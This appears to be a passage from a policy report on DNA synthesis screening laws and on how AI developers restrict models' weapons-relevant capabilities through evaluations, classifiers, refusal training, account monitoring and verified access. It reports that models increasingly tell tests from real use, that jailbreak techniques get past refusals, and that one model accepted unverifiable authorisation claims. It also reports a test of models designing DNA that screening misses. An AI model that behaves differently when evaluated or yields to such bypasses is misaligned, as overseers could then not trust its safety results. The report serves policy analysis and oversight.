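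NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them, much as the MIT researchers did. The industry's consortium had tested its members only when they joined.

The policy goes further than its predecessor on benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. New machines must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, although NIST may allow limited offline use under conditions it has checked. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that, for machines already in laboratories, the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but doesn't require them. Her comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in the journal *Science*.

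The heaviest penalties fall on buyers. The policy ties compliance to federal payments under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A grantee that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A university therefore has a strong reason to control where its laboratories buy DNA. But officials may hesitate to impose so large a penalty over one researcher's purchase, and a university that expects this will worry less about the penalty.

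The government will phase in the policy over 340 days, so it will be fully in force around 11 October 2027. As of December 2026, the rule on buying from listed suppliers has not yet taken effect.

### Buyers without federal money

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to buy DNA with a federal grant. Under the policy, officials should encourage screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for doing so.

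The policy could still affect private buyers if suppliers find it easier to screen everyone, as Kevin Esvelt, one of the MIT researchers, hopes they will. The federal government is acting like the large buyers in Maurer's theory, who can drive a lax supplier out of business if they account for enough of the market. But drug and biotechnology companies buy a great deal of DNA with their own money, so a supplier that serves only private customers may well find enough of them to stay in business.

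In January 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for companies that make and sell synthetic DNA to people in the United States, whoever funds the purchase. The rules would also apply to companies that make or resell synthesis machines.

| | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
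|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Federally funded buyers, who must use listed suppliers | Suppliers selling to any US buyer |
| Shortest order to screen | 50 letters | Left to the Commerce Department |
| How officials check suppliers | NIST tests screeners and suppliers | Audits and random test orders |
| Main penalty | Loss of federal funding, for up to five years | Damages of up to $500,000 for an individual or $750,000 for a company |
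| Review of the rules | At least every four years | At least every two years |

The damages in S. 3741 would matter most to small suppliers. A company that saves $100,000 a year by skipping its checks, and faces one award of $750,000 when officials catch it, would lose money on average once the yearly chance of detection passes about 13%. A company that saves $1 million a year would still gain even if officials caught it every year. But a court could also order it to stop, and Commerce could revoke its certification, in which case it would lose all its federally funded customers.

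To reduce the burden on honest customers, S. 3741 would let suppliers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record. The consortium cited similar trust in institutions when it defended its members' conduct in the MIT test. Faster review could write that trust into law, which is risky because a malicious employee of a respected university would also benefit from it.

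The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August 2026 and concerns the security of DNA synthesis in "interstate and foreign commerce". It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to *H.R. 10197 (119th)* on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup. S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 3741 (119th)* lists no further step. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and aims for a law early in the next Congress.

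A bill that would keep screening voluntary has advanced further. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* says it would strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". NIST would work with companies, universities and nonprofits on standards that suppliers could choose to follow. The House passed the bill in July, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*, and it is now before the Senate committee that also has S. 3741.

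### Why careful suppliers want a law

Senator Cotton's office lists the DNA makers Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the supporters of S. 3741, which would make screening compulsory. They expect the law to help them commercially as well as make the trade safer. Suppose a gene costs 90 to make and screening adds 5. A supplier that screens has to charge 95 to break even, while one that doesn't can charge 94 and make a profit of 4. A law requiring both to screen removes that advantage, and it costs the first supplier nothing extra as long as it requires no more than the supplier already does.

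NTI reports that the new policy's preamble recognises this problem. The policy takes federally funded customers away from careless suppliers, but those suppliers can still undercut their rivals when selling to everyone else.

Suppliers also want to know how much screening is enough. Nearly all the DNA companies and customers AEI interviewed said this uncertainty was the biggest burden of screening. Suppliers could not tell whether they were spending more on it than their competitors, and scientists could not predict which orders would be flagged or what paperwork would clear them. A voluntary code could also settle these questions, but only for the companies that joined.

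Fear of a scandal gives DNA suppliers another reason to support a legal requirement. Industry representatives told AEI that even a near miss could devastate the whole trade if the public blamed DNA suppliers. Careful screening can't protect a supplier from a scandal caused by a careless competitor, but a law that makes every supplier screen might.

In June 2026 the campaign for a screening law gained support from outside the DNA trade. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American DNA manufacturers in signing an open letter that asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026). The foundation organised the letter with another think tank, the Institute for Progress. The letter had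 69 signatories, according to the newsletter of a congressional commission on biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026).

GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reprints the text, in which the signatories connect DNA screening with AI. AI systems now beat virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in their own fields. The signatories call the evidence about present-day danger "genuinely mixed", but argue that lack of knowledge may soon stop fewer people from obtaining biological weapons. Someone with a dangerous design would still have to get past screening to obtain the physical DNA. The signatories also want suppliers to keep records of sequences, so that investigators could trace an attack to orders that each looked harmless on their own.

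This request cost the AI companies little, because DNA suppliers would pay for the screening. The AI companies would also benefit if it made misuse of their models less dangerous. The DNA suppliers that signed, however, were asking for a law that they would have to obey themselves.

### Is compulsory screening worth the money?

AEI's paper reports that each £1 spent on compulsory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in security benefits by making pandemics, toxin releases and other incidents less likely. The figure comes from a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of a requirement to screen orders of more than 50 letter pairs. Two of the paper's three authors work for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to the paper, the result would probably be broadly similar in the United States, and the return might even be better there because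 larger companies can spread their fixed costs over more orders.

At a benefit-cost ratio of 3.5, screening would still break even if the true benefits were only 29% of the estimate. But the estimate depends on how likely a disaster is and how much of that risk screening removes, and nobody can measure either well. If compulsory screening stopped a capable attacker no better than suppliers' checks did in the MIT test, most of the expected benefit could disappear while the costs remained. The case for a law is therefore much stronger if officials keep testing suppliers than if they only require them to own screening software.

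### Could large suppliers use the rules against newcomers?

Established companies that ask for regulation may hope to shape it in ways that keep competitors out, which economists call regulatory capture. A rule can keep newcomers out without mentioning them if most of the cost of complying is fixed. If certification and trained staff cost every supplier $200,000 a year, a company with 500,000 orders a year would pay 40 cents an order, and one with 5,000 would pay $40.

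AEI considers capture unlikely. Free screening software is available, and small suppliers tend to make long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a small part of the cost. About four companies control much of the bulk market, but AEI expects them to keep competing fiercely. Its argument about software is convincing, but its argument about staff costs is less so, because AEI also reports that expert review costs more than the software. Its evidence of industry support comes from interviews with companies and scientists who had already spoken in favour of legislation, so it may have missed small suppliers that were worried about the cost.

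The law looks fairly safe by v. Engelhardt and Maurer's test, which is whether newcomers support the stricter standard. Ansa Biotechnologies, one of the smaller specialised suppliers, has argued for it. The new federal policy also lets companies meet its requirements jointly, so a small supplier should be able to hire another company to screen orders instead of building its own system.

Screening companies may gain more than the big DNA suppliers. A rule that every order must pass through a verified screener guarantees the screening companies customers. AEI names three established commercial providers, Battelle, Aclid and RTX BBN, and Aclid has endorsed S. 3741. NIST could keep their prices down by also verifying free programs, provided it tests them to the same standard.

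### Standards that go out of date

An attacker can learn from a fixed rule what suppliers will look for. Esvelt warned that a buyer could order many pieces shorter than 50 letters from different companies and join them. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) agree that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because of advances in assembling DNA from short pieces. They also warn that AI agents may defeat many current screening methods unless developers improve those methods. All three work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that has supported DNA screening for years, and they write that they would shift their efforts elsewhere if screening became much less reliable.

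S. 3741 would have suppliers submit information about potentially dangerous orders to a shared system, which could detect when several companies had each received part of the same sequence. The system would have to protect customers' privacy, because a drug company's order can reveal what it is working on. The bill also provides a fast way to add new sequences to the list temporarily. NTI wants a final law to go further and have NIST test screeners against sequences designed with AI.

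A four-year review cycle is slow for this technology, though NIST can presumably update its list and tests between reviews. Voluntary standards also go out of date, as the government's 2010 guidance did over 13 years. A law that requires updates gives officials a deadline, though they may miss it, as the 15-month delay to NSTM-6 shows.

Gronvall objects more broadly that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch, a problem that updating a list wouldn't solve. She supports screening but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

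### Suppliers in other countries

Foreign suppliers with no American customers can ignore American law, but the new policy reaches those that sell to federally funded laboratories, which must buy from a listed supplier, whether American or foreign. In January 2026 AEI reported that only one Chinese company had attested to following the 2024 framework, although researchers said that American biotechnology firms were buying a growing share of their cheap bulk DNA from China. Chinese suppliers will now have to show that their screening works or give up federally funded customers. They can keep selling to private firms unless Congress passes a bill like S. 3741.

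Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. AEI puts the United States' share of the world market at about 55%, so most large exporters have a reason to comply. That reason is weaker for suppliers that sell mainly at home, such as the Indian companies that don't screen. S. 3741 would also leave a gap, because its definition of a supplier apparently excludes a company in California that sells only to foreign buyers. NTI wants the final bill to cover those sales.

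Hopkins also describes similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law. If these jurisdictions set different tests, a supplier that sells in all of them may have to pass each one, so Hopkins recommends that American rules follow international standards.

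### Who pays for the testing?

Almost everything that distinguishes NSTM-6 from the 2024 framework depends on NIST. It has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences, verify screeners and send test orders, much of it due before October 2027. But the policy makes those duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said NIST had a great deal to do in a short time and might not get the money.

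S. 3741 would give NIST more work but no budget for it. H.R. 3029, the voluntary bill, would authorise $5 million a year for NIST from 2027 to 2031, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law. If the testing falls behind, officials will have to postpone the October 2027 deadline or list suppliers whose screening nobody has tested, as the 2024 framework did.

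## What have AI companies done on their own to restrict weapons-relevant capabilities?

The AI companies that asked Congress to make DNA screening compulsory were already screening requests to their own models, and had started before any law required it. They want to control weapons-relevant capabilities, meaning a model's ability to give material help in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Unlike a pump maker, which ships a separate machine to each customer, an AI developer serves millions of people with one model, so it has to decide how much help the model should give with each request.

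With each major release, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish a "system card" that describes their tests and safeguards. The companies write these cards themselves, and outsiders can check only parts of them.

### Classifying the item

An exporter can check a pump's inlet size against a control list, but an AI developer has to test its model to find out how much it would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. For much of the testing, Anthropic used a variant without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do.

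Specialists in biological and chemical defence developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave it a 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. With so few raters and such different scores, the choice of experts could easily change the result.

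Another exercise gave five teams 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had only a general microbiologist. The teams with specialists scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which kind of team had written a plan, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. But all five teams used it, so the exercise can't show how well they would have done without it.

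Anthropic also ran automated tests and set a mark for each that it would consider notable.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a pathogen, task 1 | 0.81 | above 0.80 |
| Planning how to obtain a pathogen, task 2 | 0.87 | above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that suppliers' screening would miss | 1 pathogen of 10 | all 10 |

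Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* considers the virology questions much more informative than two older tests, because those questions ask about practical laboratory know-how that rarely appears in textbooks. Anthropic has less confidence in the DNA test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a living cell, and it plans to stop reporting the test.

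Testing AI models has also become less reliable, a problem officials don't face when they measure a pump. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

### Who decides when a model is too dangerous?

Test scores matter only if they lead to a decision, and a frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards a model's dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts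 a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon.

Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that any model has crossed the lower threshold, but it treats its strongest models as if they had. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers took this approach in 2025, releasing new models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI followed with an assistant that could operate a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company rated this assistant "High" for biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the rating was warranted. OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports the same decision for that model's reasoning version.

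A catch-all control requires roughly the same of an exporter with suspicions, who must act without waiting for proof. The suppliers of the 1980s seldom did this without being told to. But the rating only required the two companies to sell with safeguards, which cost much less than giving up the product.

The higher threshold is a harder test of restraint, and Anthropic has so far judged that none of its released models crosses it. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear for the earlier Mythos 5 than before, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Its September system card for Mythos 5.1 reported modest improvements, but also weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would notice. Anthropic therefore judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold, but kept the wider biology restrictions it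 had applied to Mythos 5.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an independent review of the November system card for the next version, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the same decision for that version but asks what score would have changed it. In that round of tests, 13 of 16 participants in an exercise on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with a weaker Claude model. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz doubts that this method would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

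Companies that sell pumps cannot set or change the Nuclear Suppliers Group's numerical threshold for them, even when a new product lands just above it. Anthropic writes its own threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. It can also change the threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes an updated one for new biological and chemical weapons. Governments revise control lists too, and a young technology probably needs frequent revisions.

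### Refusing part of an order

Once a model is on sale, most of the protection comes from classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes their use on Fable 5, which the company released in June. When a classifier detects a restricted biology task, the system passes the request to Opus 5, a less capable model.

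This protection depends on how much weaker the substitute is. Opus 5 scored 0.55 on the virology questions, only slightly below the 0.59 scored by Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with looser safeguards. Both scored well above the experts' average. Anthropic maintains that Opus 5 cannot help a malicious user as much, and the gap may be wider on longer tasks.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, including many that were plainly harmless, rather than delay the model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. On 7 August it introduced a more precise classifier, which reduced biology-related switches to Opus 5 by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. People could now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or laboratory results, but virology, toxicology and molecule design remained blocked. Anthropic says the retrained classifier still "generally" caught harmful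 requests, but does not report how often it missed them.

False alarms make it harder to investigate the malicious requests that a classifier catches. Suppose a developer receives a million biology requests, ten of them malicious, and its classifier flags nine of the ten but also 1% of the honest ones. The nine malicious requests are then mixed in with about 10,000 honest ones, and no company could have an expert investigate them all, as a DNA supplier does with its flagged orders. Cutting the false alarms by 85% leaves about 1,500, which is still a lot for human reviewers, but a developer could rank the flags and study the worst. Reducing false alarms therefore helps security as well as honest customers, provided the classifier still catches the same nine.

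Anthropic and OpenAI also train the Claude and GPT models to refuse harmful requests themselves, without a separate classifier. These refusals do not always become more reliable with each new model. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models, and was more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. An end-use undertaking has the same weakness when the exporter cannot verify the buyer's claims.

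### Watching the customer

A developer can see when a single account keeps trying different versions of an alarming request, which is more worrying than a one-time request that may come from a student. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. American exporters must likewise take more care once they see a red flag, but they must also investigate it.

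OpenAI tests its models against attackers who try repeatedly and adjust their approach, and it counts a model as successful only if every attempt fails. This is a demanding standard, because an attacker who made 100 independent attempts, each with a one in 1,000 chance of success, would have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. But if each failed attempt had a 5% chance of alerting a reviewer to the account, the chance that 100 of them all went unnoticed would be below 1%. Monitoring can therefore make up for some of a filter's failures, as long as the company can connect the attempts to one person, which exporters often can't do when buyers use front companies.

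OpenAI reports that Astra resisted these attacks better than earlier models did, in results that exclude the added protection of its classifiers. Half of the prompts in one set of tests came from an attacking program whose output OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise those prompts. The results are encouraging, but a company's own testers may miss attacks that a determined outsider would think of.

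Anthropic also pays contractors to monitor public forums and black markets for leaked passwords and working methods for bypassing its safeguards. It offers substantial rewards to anyone who reports a method that defeats those safeguards broadly.

### Access for verified researchers

Blocking AI models from answering virology questions mostly inconveniences virologists. In August 2026, Anthropic said in *Expanding support for scientists* that academic researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to its Opus models for the time being. It was working with the US government to set up an access scheme for life scientists and had enrolled the first participants. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply for access to Mythos through an expanded version of the scheme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

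Anthropic says its staff manually vet users whom it exempts from its classifiers. They check whether the user's organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protects its information. Information security matters because an intruder who took over a verified account would also get its privileges.

This resembles a general licence in export control. The developer approves a customer in advance, and the customer can then make many requests that would otherwise be blocked. A vaccine laboratory, for example, does not have to explain every experiment. But the developer is then relying heavily on one decision about an institution, as some DNA suppliers did in the MIT test purchases, so it still has to monitor what verified users do.

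The US government's involvement may help with a problem Leybold had in the 1990s, when it could not get reliable information about its buyers. An AI company can check that an institute exists, but officials are more likely to know whether a foreign weapons programme is behind it.

### Holding a model back

The strongest measure is refusing to release a model. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI decides what is sufficient, so the promise amounts to a delay of whatever length the company thinks necessary.

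OpenAI's clearest recent example is its limit on access to hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra. Before releasing the model, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that only a group of testers would initially get its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and that defenders would get wider access later. It also paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet its new security rules. OpenAI lost time and some early sales through these steps, but it could still sell the model's other abilities. Similarly, Anthropic could still sell Fable 5 to programmers and accountants from the first day, despite its broad block on biology.

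Leybold lost whole orders when it refused sales in 1992. AI developers can usually remove the dangerous part of a product and sell the rest, so restraint costs them less and is probably easier to keep up. They have not yet faced a case in which customers most wanted the dangerous ability.

### Models that anyone can download

All of these measures except testing and withholding depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights. Once the weights are published, the developer can't filter requests, watch accounts or take the model back, so releasing them is closer to publishing a blueprint than to selling a pump. Developers who keep their weights private try to protect them from theft because it would cause the same loss of control.

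Most specialised biological models, which work with DNA, RNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language, are open-weight, and many come from universities and nonprofit institutes. Their developers' main safeguard has been to choose the training data. The Arc Institute, a US nonprofit, released Evo 2 in 2025 and trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, also left viral sequences out of the training data for the open version of its protein model ESM3, and made the largest version available only through its own service.

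These decisions resemble Leo Szilard's effort to keep nuclear research out of print. They also make the model less useful to scientists who study those viruses for good reasons. A maker that publishes weights has only one chance to get the decision right. It cannot learn afterwards who used the model or for what, so even a very conscientious institute has nothing to report to the authorities.

The danger from these specialised tools is hard to compare with that from a chatbot. Using them well takes training, and a dangerous design would still have to get past DNA screening. The distinction between specialised and general models is also becoming less clear. Anthropic now tests whether Claude can match 57 skilled people at designing RNA sequences, and whether it can predict the behaviour of altered virus shells better than specialised protein models. If general models overtake the specialised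 ones, more of this work will move to services that can check their customers, but only while the best general models stay closed.

### The White House promises

Developers have also made promises to governments, and outsiders can judge their conduct by these promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm look for dangers in their models, including the potential to help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, and to share information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat safeguards.

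The information-sharing promise is the closest equivalent to an exporter's report of a suspicious enquiry, but it is looser because a company could keep the promise by describing a general method of attack without naming a customer.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each quoted word for word from the text. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses did not count.

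The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies that had signed earlier tended to score higher. Neither pattern proves that signing or joining made companies safer, since those with the most advanced models had the most reason to sign early, join the forum and score well.

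The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. The three indicators were security practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on all three.

### Did they fail to act or fail to tell?

These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company that scored 50% may have kept anywhere from half of its promises to all of them, assuming that what it published was true. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company that disclosed nothing broke that commitment but may have kept the other seven.

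Silence about security is particularly hard to interpret. A company might not describe how it catches disloyal employees because it wants to protect an effective system, or because it has no system at all. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the first reason but think most companies could say more without harming themselves. Some low scores are less concerning because several signatories largely don't develop models and so had few weights to protect.

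Companies could also meet the commitments formally while doing little. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could argue that it had promised very little. Many terms were vague, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. Wang and colleagues could not tell how much the companies had changed their behaviour because of the promises and how much they would have done anyway. They recommend precise wording, commitments suited to each company's role, and a public report six months later on what each signatory had done. Researchers could use emissions data to check on Responsible Care's members, but AI companies publish no equivalent figures on the dangerous requests their models answer.

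At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, made more specific promises. They agreed to publish frameworks defining when a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, though most such work remained voluntary and only a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of it into law. Readers can check whether a framework exists, but they cannot tell from it whether the company would obey its own limits when a valuable model exceeded them.

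*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives a less favourable assessment. It compared six ways of governing AI, from court rules on sentencing software to the European Union's AI Act, and described the leading developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six. These are one analyst's judgements, and Rost presents the patterns as hypotheses for others to test. Under one of Rost's criteria, real accountability requires that outsiders can see what a company does, make it justify itself to a competent body, and impose consequences if the answer is poor. System cards go some way towards meeting the first condition, but Anthropic does not have to answer when Mowshowitz asks what test result would have triggered the next threshold.

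## Would self-policing by AI companies survive competition without law?

A company that writes its own danger threshold can also move it when a competitor pulls ahead. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

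Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a similar provision by 2024. If a rival crossed a danger threshold without comparable safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to halt training unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. It argued that a pause by one developer would do little good while others continued.

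Some commitments have become stricter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.

A pump maker could also argue that refusing an order is pointless because a rival will fill it. For AI, that argument fully holds only if the rival's model is equally capable. Suppose a rival's poorly guarded model gives an attacker a 2% chance of success, and a stronger model without safeguards would give 5%. Safeguards on the stronger model can still remove up to three percentage points of risk, even if the rival's model stays poorly guarded.

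OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is weak by itself, because it would let careful companies lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one. If nine developers made this promise and blocked 95% of dangerous requests while a tenth blocked 20%, all nine could drop to 21% without breaking it. Nearly all the protection comes from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

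### What would a careless developer gain?

Safeguards already differ widely between developers. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, tested models using a common technique for getting around refusals. The most secure model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models in the comparison answered 8%. These models are now old and the requests were not only about weapons, so the gap today could be larger or smaller.

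Open-weight releases remove more of the protection, because people who download a model can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* reports that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026 and then published the full weights.

A pump maker that abandons voluntary controls earns the profit on a large order. An AI developer that does the same earns almost nothing from a would-be poisoner's subscription and gains mainly by keeping honest customers who are tired of false alarms. If a developer has 10 million subscribers, 300,000 of whom use it for biology, and an overcautious filter drives away a tenth of those, it loses 30,000 subscribers, or 0.3% of the total, which it can probably afford.

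Withholding a model while rivals sell theirs costs a company far more than releasing it with a filter. This may be why Anthropic released Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked instead of waiting for a better filter. Competition is therefore more likely to weaken promises to delay or withhold a model than promises to filter it.

### Do customers and investors reward restraint?

Amodei thinks the market can push developers towards caution, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. These are the recollections of a chief executive with an interest in the theory, but the mechanism is plausible, because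 skilled researchers are scarce and can see more of a company's conduct than its customers can.

Maurer's theory of private standards depends on large buyers wanting stricter suppliers, but one very large buyer, the US government, has punished an AI company for being strict. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first time it had applied that designation to an American company. The dispute was not about helping strangers make weapons, but it shows that a powerful buyer can punish a supplier for keeping its limits.

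Investors have not obviously punished restraint. In September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race, with two consecutive profitable quarters. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

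These facts show that a company can be fairly cautious and still raise money, but not that its caution attracted the investors, who may simply have liked the product. A better test would be a case in which a developer lost a large amount of revenue by withholding a model and then found investors more willing to fund it, but no such case seems to be on record.

### What the law already requires

California and the European Union have turned some of these promises into legal duties. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Such a company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also report critical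 safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

SB 53 leaves most of the framework's contents to the company. A developer that promises a specific test and skips it breaks the law, but a violation is much harder to catch if the developer promised only "appropriate" measures. The law therefore encourages companies to keep their promises but also to make them vaguer. The $1 million penalty is also small for a company with $10 billion in yearly sales, which takes in that much in less than an hour.

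The EU's AI Act is stricter. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the developer publishes the model's weights. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for the same company. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which requires signatories to assess the risk that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to its models in Europe. In mid-2026 the European Commission was still preparing to enforce key provisions, so there is little evidence yet of how strict enforcement will be.

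New York has also passed laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. There is still no comparable federal law.

### Voluntary testing, then an export order

The Trump administration preferred cooperation. A draft executive order in May 2026 would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before its wider release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled the signing and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* also describes pushback from industry figures, including the investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI.

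The order that Trump signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days. It states that it gives no authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that the order also told three agencies to use a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which models count as "covered". A model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens might therefore not be covered. The best general-purpose models tend to be good at both, so this gap probably matters most for specialised biological models.

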